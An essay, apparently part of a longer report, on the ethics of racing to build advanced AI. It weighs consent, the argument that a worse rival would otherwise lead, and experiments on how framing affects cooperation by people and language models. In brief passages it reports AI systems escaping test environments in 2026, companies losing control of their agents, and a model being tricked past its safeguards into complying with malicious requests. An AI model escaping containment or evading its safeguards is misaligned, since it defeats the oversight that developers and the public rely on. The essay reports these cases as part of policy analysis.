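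For someone who judges actions only by their total results, consent matters much less than whether racing does more good than harm. Applbaum concedes that this view offers no deep objection to an adversarial system whose benefits match its burdens. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being. If so, some developers and their critics may disagree about ethics as well as about the size of the danger.

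Whether this reply succeeds depends heavily on the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, and every life equally, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. The argument for speed therefore succeeds if the danger is tiny or if researchers would learn almost nothing in the extra year, but large benefits alone are not enough.

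Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A patient with a terminal illness might reasonably accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a good chance of an earlier cure. A healthy child would gain far less from the earlier cure and could lose a whole lifetime. The patient cannot consent for the child, so a developer cannot defend the risk by saying it is in everyone's interest.

A more practical substitute for unanimous consent is a public decision about how much risk to allow, enforced by inspectors, as with railways and power stations. Häggström similarly asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Even that consent would be incomplete if only one country voted. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population and cannot accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else. An international agreement would have a better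 claim to represent the bystanders, though many governments would sign it without asking their own people.

Public approval of a faster programme would not make it acceptable for its managers to lie about test results or attack a rival's data centre. A company that races without that approval can still argue that, if it held back, a less careful developer would expose the same bystanders to a greater risk.

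## The argument that someone worse will build it

The claim that a less careful developer would otherwise take over is probably the most common moral defence of racing, and both companies and governments use it. In full, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. If we hold back, a less careful or more dangerous competitor will lead.
3. Our taking part does not add enough risk to outweigh the benefit of keeping that competitor from leading.
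4. It is permissible to impose some risk on people who have not agreed to it in order to prevent a greater one.
5. So we may race.

Aschenbrenner makes one of the strongest cases for this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), using the Gulf War of 1991 as a comparison. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. A dictator with that lead could also rule through robots that never rebel, so the dictatorship might last forever. Aschenbrenner also argues that a longer lead would help with safety, because with two years over China the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment and stay ahead, but with two months it could not.

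In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would keep going. By September he wanted a slowdown, but Bauschard notes that he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. In November, Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His version of the argument justifies staying ahead, which may require much less than full speed. A country already a year ahead of the rival it fears has no reason to extend its lead to two years unless it plans to use the extra time for safety.

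### Whether someone will build it anyway

Amodei thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. It is also worth trillions of dollars a year, so he doubts anyone could persuade authoritarian states to give it up.

Grace (2022) replies in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often hold back valuable technologies. Early genetic engineers agreed to a moratorium on their own research. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though no explicit international agreement prevents it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. That ban may well have been a mistake, but it shows that a society can hold back a technology even when doing so greatly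 harms that society.

These examples show that people can stop a profitable technology, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that could decide a war. A country that bans cloning does not have to fear conquest by a country that allows it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Most countries have refrained from building them, but the great powers have not given theirs up.

Amodei's own proposals also count against the first premise. He wants to deny China advanced chips and expects this to slow authoritarian states for a few years. If he is right, when China gets powerful AI depends a great deal on what other countries do. The chip shortage would also help inspectors verify a joint slowdown. Amodei rejects theoretical arguments that AI will inevitably turn against humanity because neat stories about complex systems often prove wrong, and we should be just as cautious about the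 claim that no government will ever agree to stop.

The premise is much more plausible if it means only that someone will build advanced AI eventually. But a competitor's choices can affect when that happens and how much safety research comes first.

### How much worse the rival would be

A rival may be worse because it is less careful or because it would do more harm if it succeeded. On care, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a finding by the American government's testing centre that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

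This is a large gap, but it concerns misuse. A model's willingness to help a criminal is weak evidence of whether its developer would lose control of a more powerful one. The 2026 escapes from test environments that Mascellino and others reported all involved American companies. This does not show that Chinese laboratories are safer, because those American companies also had the strongest models and may have been more willing to admit accidents.

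The case that China would do more harm if it succeeded is mostly political. Amodei points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, a limit that AI could remove. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead in AI. However, a government can be brutal at home without wanting to conquer the world. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but considers its record and its threats against a free neighbour alarming enough.

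Besides China, Amodei's list of dangers includes democracies with advanced AI, which he ranks second, and AI companies, which he ranks fourth. He includes democracies because an army of drones would need so few people to run it that even an elected government might turn it on its own citizens. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because nobody knows which values are right, so societies need competition and criticism to correct their mistakes. That is a good reason to keep unchallengeable power away from Beijing, the White House and any company.

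The second premise also depends on who "we" are, a word Grace complains people use too loosely. If every American company stopped for several years, China might well take the lead. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. Only the last American company still racing could say that its withdrawal would put China in front. Anthropic may believe it is more careful than OpenAI, but it cannot justify racing OpenAI by pointing to how Beijing treats dissidents.

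### What joining the race adds

Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company could build the same system with a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters.

| Situation | Careful company's risk | Rival's risk | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
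| The careful company stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It joins and nobody changes their behaviour | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| The rival cuts testing to keep up | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| The careful company then cuts some testing too | 14% | 30% | 22% |

Joining looks worthwhile until the rival reacts. In the last row, joining has made the world more dangerous, even though the careful company's managers could still truthfully say that their system is less than half as risky as their rival's.

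A leader can also speed up its rivals by giving them something to copy. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind partly through distillation, in which a developer uses a stronger model's outputs to train its own. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key methods, or even finished models, from poorly protected American laboratories. In either case, some of the work Americans do to beat China also helps China. Better security would reduce this problem.

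Anthropic accepts that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models with less testing, and thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by tightening chip controls and preventing distillation. Bauschard warns that China might see such a lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

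Holding back can help even if the rival keeps racing. Grace gives an example in which AI has a 7% chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety. Your rival spends everything on speed, but half of your safety work also protects its system. If you race too, you have an even chance of winning, and the danger stays at 7%. If you work only on safety, you are certain to lose, but your rival gets halfway to full safety, and the danger falls to 3.5%, assuming that this halves it. The rival would be slightly more likely than you to waste a safe victory, but putting everything into safety is still the better choice in Grace's model. The result would change if the rival ignored your research.

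The table above leaves out the fear of living under the rival. In its last row, joining raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but lowers the chance that the rival wins and keeps control from 80% to 35%. Anyone who thinks the rival's victory would be more than about 4% as bad as a catastrophe should therefore want to join. If the race raised both competitors' risk of catastrophe to 40%, the rival's victory would have to be more than 40% as bad. A government that dreads its enemy can have a strong case for racing even if it is no more careful than that enemy. The case is much weaker between Google and OpenAI, because either winner would be subject to the same laws unless it became too powerful for the government to enforce them.

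### Choosing the lesser evil

Most people accept something like the fourth premise. For example, they would agree that firefighters may burn a strip of forest, including somebody's cabin, to stop a fire that would destroy a town. The firefighters can say that the bigger fire was coming anyway, that no gentler method would have stopped it, and that they did not start it. Competitors in an AI race can seldom say all three. Often each helps to create the danger by building advanced AI, because it expects its rival to build it more carelessly.

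Lack of consent is less of a problem if racing reduces the same danger that it creates. If a careful company could lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 20% to 15%, bystanders would have good reason to agree, even though nobody could ask them all. But in the last row of the table, everyone's risk goes up so that one competitor is less likely to live under another. An American might accept that trade, but a farmer in Malawi who would be equally powerless under either superpower would get only the extra risk. The farmer might still want the United States to win if China would rule Africa much more harshly, but an American government cannot assume this on the farmer's behalf.

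### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with greater zeal.

If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will probably take longer to develop. Williams doubted that this was right, let alone obvious. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, different from any responsibility for what others do after we refuse. If George must abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful, he loses his integrity, because other people's projects then determine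 how he acts.

A critic might say that George is letting other people come to harm because he is squeamish. Williams replied that this treats George's revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, to be weighed against other feelings, when it expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. The reply is persuasive when little is at stake besides George's career, but less so if his refusal would bring a terrible weapon years closer.

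Williams paired this with the case of Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams was more willing to accept that Jim should take the offer, but he did not think the choice was easy. The villagers beg Jim to do it, whereas nobody has asked most of the people endangered by an AI race whether they agree to it. Williams also remarked that if Jim refused and the captain said Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. Likewise, a laboratory that keeps racing after its competitor stops is responsible for its own decision.

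George's case resembles an individual engineer's choice more closely than an AI company's. By taking the job, George keeps the keener chemist out of it, but a new AI company does not take the place of an old one. An engineer who accepts an offer from a laboratory does keep someone else out, if the laboratory would otherwise have hired another candidate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because George does good by working with less enthusiasm than the other chemist would, and a company hoping to lead is unlikely to want that from its engineers.

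Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, judged such cases by their consequences. On this view, if George's refusal made no difference at all, the argument "if I don't, someone else will" would succeed. But Glover thought people accepted it too quickly, since a hired killer could use it too. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some colleagues may then refuse as well. A scientist who took the job and secretly worked slowly would have to lie constantly, and might become dishonest in the rest of life too. Glover admitted that these side effects would not always be enough to justify refusing, for example if the scientist had no influence, a large family and no other prospects.

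One of Glover's side effects, the spiral, could matter a great deal in an AI race. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, so even a small sale can have a large effect. Similarly, a company that joins the race may convince investors to back its rivals, while one that slows down may make it easier for another to slow down. A spiral starts only if others are nearly ready to follow, so a small company slowing down alone might achieve nothing.

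Glover also imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that when many acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. By this reasoning, if ten laboratories each raised the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, none could dismiss its contribution as negligible. This does not settle the case where someone else would add the same risk if a laboratory withdrew.

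Glover also did not think we could settle the matter by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. A nuclear power that followed this test without considering how its enemies would react might disarm alone and be destroyed. Defenders of racing are therefore right to care about what their rivals will do, but they would be wrong to treat a guess about it as a certainty.

*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes another problem Glover discussed. If people believed that harmful acts are acceptable when they make no difference, they would use this to excuse acts that do make one. Glover therefore considered whether such a principle should be kept secret. AI companies and governments have instead argued publicly that someone else will build the technology anyway, and each time one of them does so, its rivals have another reason to think it will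 not stop.

### When every competitor uses the argument

In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But Bob might start running anyway, and another person, who knows the ice may break, thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Bob can think the same about that person.

A Chinese official could use the argument as easily as an American one. The official could point out that Trump refuses to slow down, that his administration wants global dominance in AI and that American companies have lost control of their agents. If the United States will build superintelligence whatever China does, China gains nothing by holding back. Each government's decision to race then makes true the other's first premise, that its rival will build superintelligence anyway.

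However, if the second premise is about care, it cannot be true for everyone. If five laboratories each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A laboratory's confidence in its own caution is therefore poor evidence that it is the most careful, and the laboratory should give more weight to outside tests and its accident record. The argument may still hold for a laboratory that really is the most careful.

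If the second premise is about power rather than care, both sides may be right by their own standards, since the United States and China may each have good reason to fear the other's dominance. Both could then accept the argument, race, and end up with a greater risk of catastrophe than either wanted.

Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can correctly say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone changes nothing. Likewise, two laboratories that would each have caused a catastrophe cannot both be excused on the grounds that the other would have caused it anyway.

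Grace also sees hope in the symmetry. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it can propose that both slow down. The same is true of the United States if China is the one kept from slowing down by fear.

### Promises with conditions

A competitor can respond to the symmetry of this argument by promising to stop if its rival verifiably stops. If it is racing only because someone worse would otherwise lead, it should be glad to make this promise, since a rival that has stopped is no longer about to take the lead. A refusal suggests either that the competitor has another reason to race, such as profit or a desire to dominate, or that it doesn't believe anyone could verify that the rival had stopped.

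The second reason can be sincere. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty on superintelligence would be very unstable, because either country could break it and gain a decisive lead within months. Amodei had similar doubts in January, though by September his plan included an attempt at global coordination. Better verification would therefore make an agreement easier to keep and also weaken the case for racing.

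A believable promise from the United States would also take away part of China's excuse for building superintelligence, because China could no longer say that the United States would build it whatever China did. In a stag hunt, this might give China the assurance it needs to hold back.

But two competitors can both keep this promise and go on racing, unless they set a common date or one of them goes first. A competitor can also make its promise depend on conditions that nobody could meet, such as perfect verification of every developer in the world. A sincere competitor would help to meet its conditions, for example by admitting inspectors before its rival does.

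A competitor that promises to stop when its rivals do must still justify racing until then. A factory owner who promises to stop poisoning a river when the factory upstream stops is still poisoning it today. If the four premises are true, racing may be permissible until the rivals stop. If one of them is false, the promise does not make it right to race in the meantime. A competitor therefore also needs a limit that does not depend on its rivals, such as a level of danger at which it will stop even if they continue.

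The people an AI race puts at risk are usually not parties to a promise to stop it. If the United States and China promise each other to stop, they can later agree to start again without either breaking its word. A treaty that gave other countries a say in whether the race could resume would protect bystanders better.

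## Evidence that framing changes behaviour

A promise to stop helps only if the rival believes it, and the rival may not believe a government that promises restraint in private while its leaders talk in public about winning a race. Some critics of race talk go further and argue that it can start a race nobody wanted. Psychologists and economists have tested a version of this idea by having people play the same game under different names.

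Suppose a minister has to decide whether to join an international slowdown, and officials title the same briefing either "Winning the AI race" or "Preventing AI accidents". The first title could make the minister care more about being ahead. It could also make the minister expect the rival to race, without changing what the minister wants. It could direct attention to subsidies and export controls, so that nobody thinks of inspections. Or it could make sabotage seem acceptable, as it might in a war. These effects can occur together, but they call for different remedies. For example, good evidence about the rival's plans can correct a mistaken expectation, but it will not help if the minister simply wants to be first.

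### One game with two names

In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some students heard that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game. Students cooperated significantly more in the Community Game. Peers had picked the students for how likely they seemed to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict how they played. According to the economist Johanna Mollerstrom, who describes the study in a doctoral thesis, 40 Israeli pilot trainees behaved similarly when they played a "Bursa Game" or a "Kommuna Game".

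The trainees expected more cooperation from one another in the Kommuna Game. Their flight instructors, who had to predict the trainees' choices, expected the name to make no difference, and a group of students who had not played also underestimated its effect. Outside observers of a rivalry may therefore underestimate how much its name affects the people in it.

These results don't show whether the name changed what players wanted or what they expected. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Social framing effects* (2012). The details are in the thesis by Mollerstrom, one of the four researchers. Pairs of Swedish students played a prisoner's dilemma once, for real money. Each got 50 kronor (about $7) if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, that student got 80 and the other got 5.

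When the researchers called the game the Stock Market Game, 26.4% of students cooperated, compared with 44.9% when they called it the Community Game. If we pair students at random, both cooperate in about 7% of Stock Market pairs and 20% of Community pairs. The friendlier name nearly triples joint cooperation, but at least one student still doesn't cooperate in about 80% of Community pairs.

In another version, a computer chose for the other student, cooperating as often as real players had. That student knew nothing about the game but still received the money. The game's name made almost no difference, with cooperation at 26.8% and 28.7% under the two names. If "Community" made students kinder, or made it feel wrong to take the larger payoff, it should have raised cooperation here too. The name also had no effect on a later group of 137 students whose passive partners could see what they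 chose, so a wish to look generous is probably not the explanation.

Finally, the researchers had 272 students play in turn, so that the second player could respond to the first. The name again made no significant difference. We would expect this if the name works by changing what players expect each other to do, because the second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do.

Expectations would not matter to a purely selfish student, who gains at least 15 kronor by defecting whatever the partner does. But suppose a student would feel so bad about exploiting a cooperative partner that taking 80 kronor would be worth only 30 to them. For this student the game is a stag hunt, although it is still a prisoner's dilemma in money. Cooperating is better if the partner is more than 43% likely to cooperate. A student who correctly guessed the cooperation rates would therefore cooperate in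 the Community Game and defect in the Stock Market Game, even though their feelings were the same in both. To explain the computer result as well, we have to assume that students feel less guilty towards someone who did not choose to cooperate.

The evidence that the game's name doesn't change what people want is weaker than it looks. In the original comparison, the Community name raised cooperation from 33% to 53% at one college and from 21% to 35% at the Stockholm School of Economics. The later experiments used only Stockholm students. The one in which students played in turn had only about 68 students in each role under each name, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the 14 points originally found at that school.

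### Names that did nothing or backfired

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (2014) lists several studies in which a community label increased cooperation. It also cites a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in an "international negotiation" than in "economic bargaining". This suggests that diplomats and business people might approach the same AI agreement differently.

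Other researchers have failed to find the effect or have found the opposite. Mollerstrom mentions two failures to find it, one among people who had a low opinion of their own community. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players took turns contributing to a group project over several rounds, and they contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about one another. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports mixed framing effects, and finds that both preferences and beliefs help predict who cooperates.

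The effect of a name therefore depends on what people associate with it and what they think others associate with it. "Partnership" might reassure officials who remember a successful treaty and alarm those who remember a broken one.

People also differ in how readily they see the world as zero-sum. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 US residents about whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. Those who thought so were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and restrictions on immigration. Their answers were related to family history, including whether the family had been upwardly mobile and whether ancestors had been enslaved. These are correlations, so they don't show that persuading someone to think in zero-sum terms would change the policies they support. They suggest that talk of an AI race will seem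 more natural to some voters than to others, and that these voters won't all be in one party.

### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited about 340 people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, two players acting as companies chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player got 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100, or the two split it if they tied.

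A winner could lose everything, however. The chance of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The loser faced no such danger. If players had to be either always safe or always unsafe, they could expect these payoffs over a race of average length:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only you unsafe | Only your rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
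|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With these two strategies, the race is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%. At 60%, a player should play safe only if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will too, but at 90%, being 3% sure is enough. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

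One reason may be that players could also make just one unsafe choice. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, that is enough to win. Even at the highest risk setting, it carries only a 10% chance of losing everything and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation.

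Every participant heard the same story about competing companies, so the experiment cannot show how calling something a race affects behaviour. But it suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking. If talk of a race leads one competitor to take the first unsafe step, the other may follow even if it ignored that talk.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on this race. People had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

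GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. A program that grouped similar games identified eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly cautious ones. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A simulation that used copies of one model in place of a country's officials would therefore leave out most of the disagreement among real people.

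Pham and colleagues described each company's executive at six levels of willingness to take risks. Going from the lowest to the highest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The description practically tells the model what to do, so this result shows sensitivity to instructions more than to framing. They also wrote a description of an executive who sees the contest as zero-sum, which would be a closer test of race talk, but they report no separate result for it.

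One experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, varied the story but kept the rules the same. The model never chose unsafe development in a story about technology, but in other stories it did so up to about a third of the time. However, it could barely follow the game. In a related test, it correctly updated the state of the race only 12.5% of the time. The result shows that the story affected the model's choices, but not that it changed the model's view of a contest it understood.

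Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The rate was 77% in games of chicken, 57% in stag hunts and 47% in prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, it ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

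Adding numerical payoffs to stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the rate at which models reached the best joint outcome by almost 11 percentage points on average, although several models hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

A payoff table is therefore also a frame, and it seems to affect what models choose. The models may have learned from textbooks that defecting is the correct answer to a prisoner's dilemma. The stories also include details that the table omits, such as civilians whom a faulty weapon might kill, so a model that cooperates in the story and defects in the table may be responding sensibly to different information. An official who asks a model for advice should describe the situation in several ways and see whether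 the answer changes.

The order of the options also mattered. When two copies had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the order in which each saw the options lowered their success by 10.5 points. This is one of the few results here about which options stand out, because experiments with two fixed choices cannot show whether a frame makes people overlook a third.

### Can talk of a race start one?

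Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this language is already weakening safety rules, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. That belief makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow developers down, and if getting there first adds more to security than careless development takes away. People who talk only about winning can easily assume all three.

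Many American arguments against regulating AI invoke competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. OpenAI and Google both cited competition with China in arguing against a patchwork of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters of the moratorium warned that America would lose to China without it.

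China's government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri links this to a wish to keep Chinese companies competitive, but admits that outsiders must infer the government's motives from its public statements. Abiri also blames rivalry for weak international agreements, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, whose only binding commitment was to meet again.

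This is good evidence that politicians and companies use the race as an argument, but weaker evidence that the argument changes what they do. A company that dislikes regulation will oppose it anyway, and if it couldn't cite China, it could cite jobs or start-ups. The moratorium also failed to become law, although both parties wanted to beat China. In 2026 Trump kept talking about winning while agreeing with Xi on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

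Even if race talk changes expectations, its effect depends on the game. In the earlier stag hunt with a 15% chance of catastrophe, each side should hold back if it is more than 63% sure that the other will. Suppose both are 70% sure, but then each hears the other's leaders promise to win the race, and its confidence falls to 55%. Racing is now the better choice for each, although neither has changed its goals or its estimate of the danger. When both race, each has an expected payoff of −1.35, compared with 0 if both had held back.

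As in the security dilemma, each side then takes the other's response as proof that it was right to worry. A few speeches may have been enough to start the race, but ending it will probably take more than a few friendlier ones, because each side's confidence has to rise back above 63% while it can see its rival racing.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race or a partnership cannot change whether the sides race, because racing is better whether a side is 1% or 99% sure that its rival will hold back. If the game continues over many rounds, though, expectations can matter, because each side may hold back in the hope that the other will keep doing so.

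Race talk can also change the game by changing what leaders want. The earlier 15% risk makes the game a stag hunt only because it is above Papenhausen's 10% limit. If years of speeches about national greatness doubled the value leaders place on winning, the limit would rise to 18%, and the same 15% risk would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would then require enforcement, however much the leaders trusted each other. This harm would last longer than a mistaken expectation, which good inspections could correct.

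In a game of chicken, a leader may talk tough to make the rival give way, and reassurance can backfire. When Cobben and colleagues let models exchange messages before playing, joint crashes rose from 6% to 26%, and with agreements that were supposed to be binding, to 38%. Models that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight. Anyone who wants to replace race talk with friendlier language should first consider which game the competitors are in.

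### From students to governments

The most obvious difference between these experiments and an AI race is the stakes, but larger stakes don't always reduce cooperation. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) studied a television game show in which two contestants each chose "friend" or "foe". Almost half chose to cooperate, and the rate was the same whether they were playing for $200 or more than $10,000.

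But the show did not compare two names for the game, so it is not evidence on whether framing effects persist when the stakes are high. Contestants also had less reason to defect than in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant who expected the other to choose "foe" lost nothing by choosing "friend". And $10,000 is still very little compared with the survival of a company or a country.

The strength of a framing effect may depend more on how much people know about each other than on how much money is at stake. The Swedish students knew almost nothing about their partners except that they were playing a game with the same name. A government deciding whether to trust China has intelligence reports, trade figures and decades of history, so a label should change its expectations less. Framing is likely to matter most when this evidence is ambiguous, for example when satellite images show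 a new data centre but not what it is for.

In the laboratory, both players also heard the same name for the game and could assume the other had too. The United States talks about dominance while China talks about cooperation, and each can dismiss the other's language as propaganda. A joint statement would resemble the experiments more closely, because both governments would know that the other had accepted the same words.

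Governments and companies also decide in groups. If one minister in a cabinet sees a race and another sees a shared danger, their argument could expose a misleading frame. A group could also entrench one, if officials who want promotion repeat the president's favourite phrase. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Game Are You Playing?* treats the Wall Street and Community study as a clue to the right culture for a business. That is a reasonable suggestion, but a culture includes pay and promotion as well as words, so renaming a sales contest will not change much if the winner still gets the bonus.

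The AI race experiment also differs from the real contest in that its players risked only their own winnings, so one player's unsafe choice could not destroy the other. If a mistake could cause a disaster for everyone, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because they expected their rival to cause the disaster anyway.

The most useful next experiment would involve people who make such decisions for a living. Researchers could run a crisis exercise like Intelligence Rising with many groups of officials and company managers, varying only whether the briefing described a race or a shared safety problem. Before each decision, they could ask players how much they valued winning, what they expected the other side to do, which options they had considered and which they thought were wrong. If the race briefing changed only what players expected of the other side, inspections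 and reliable promises would be the natural remedy, but these would not be enough if the briefing also made sabotage seem acceptable.
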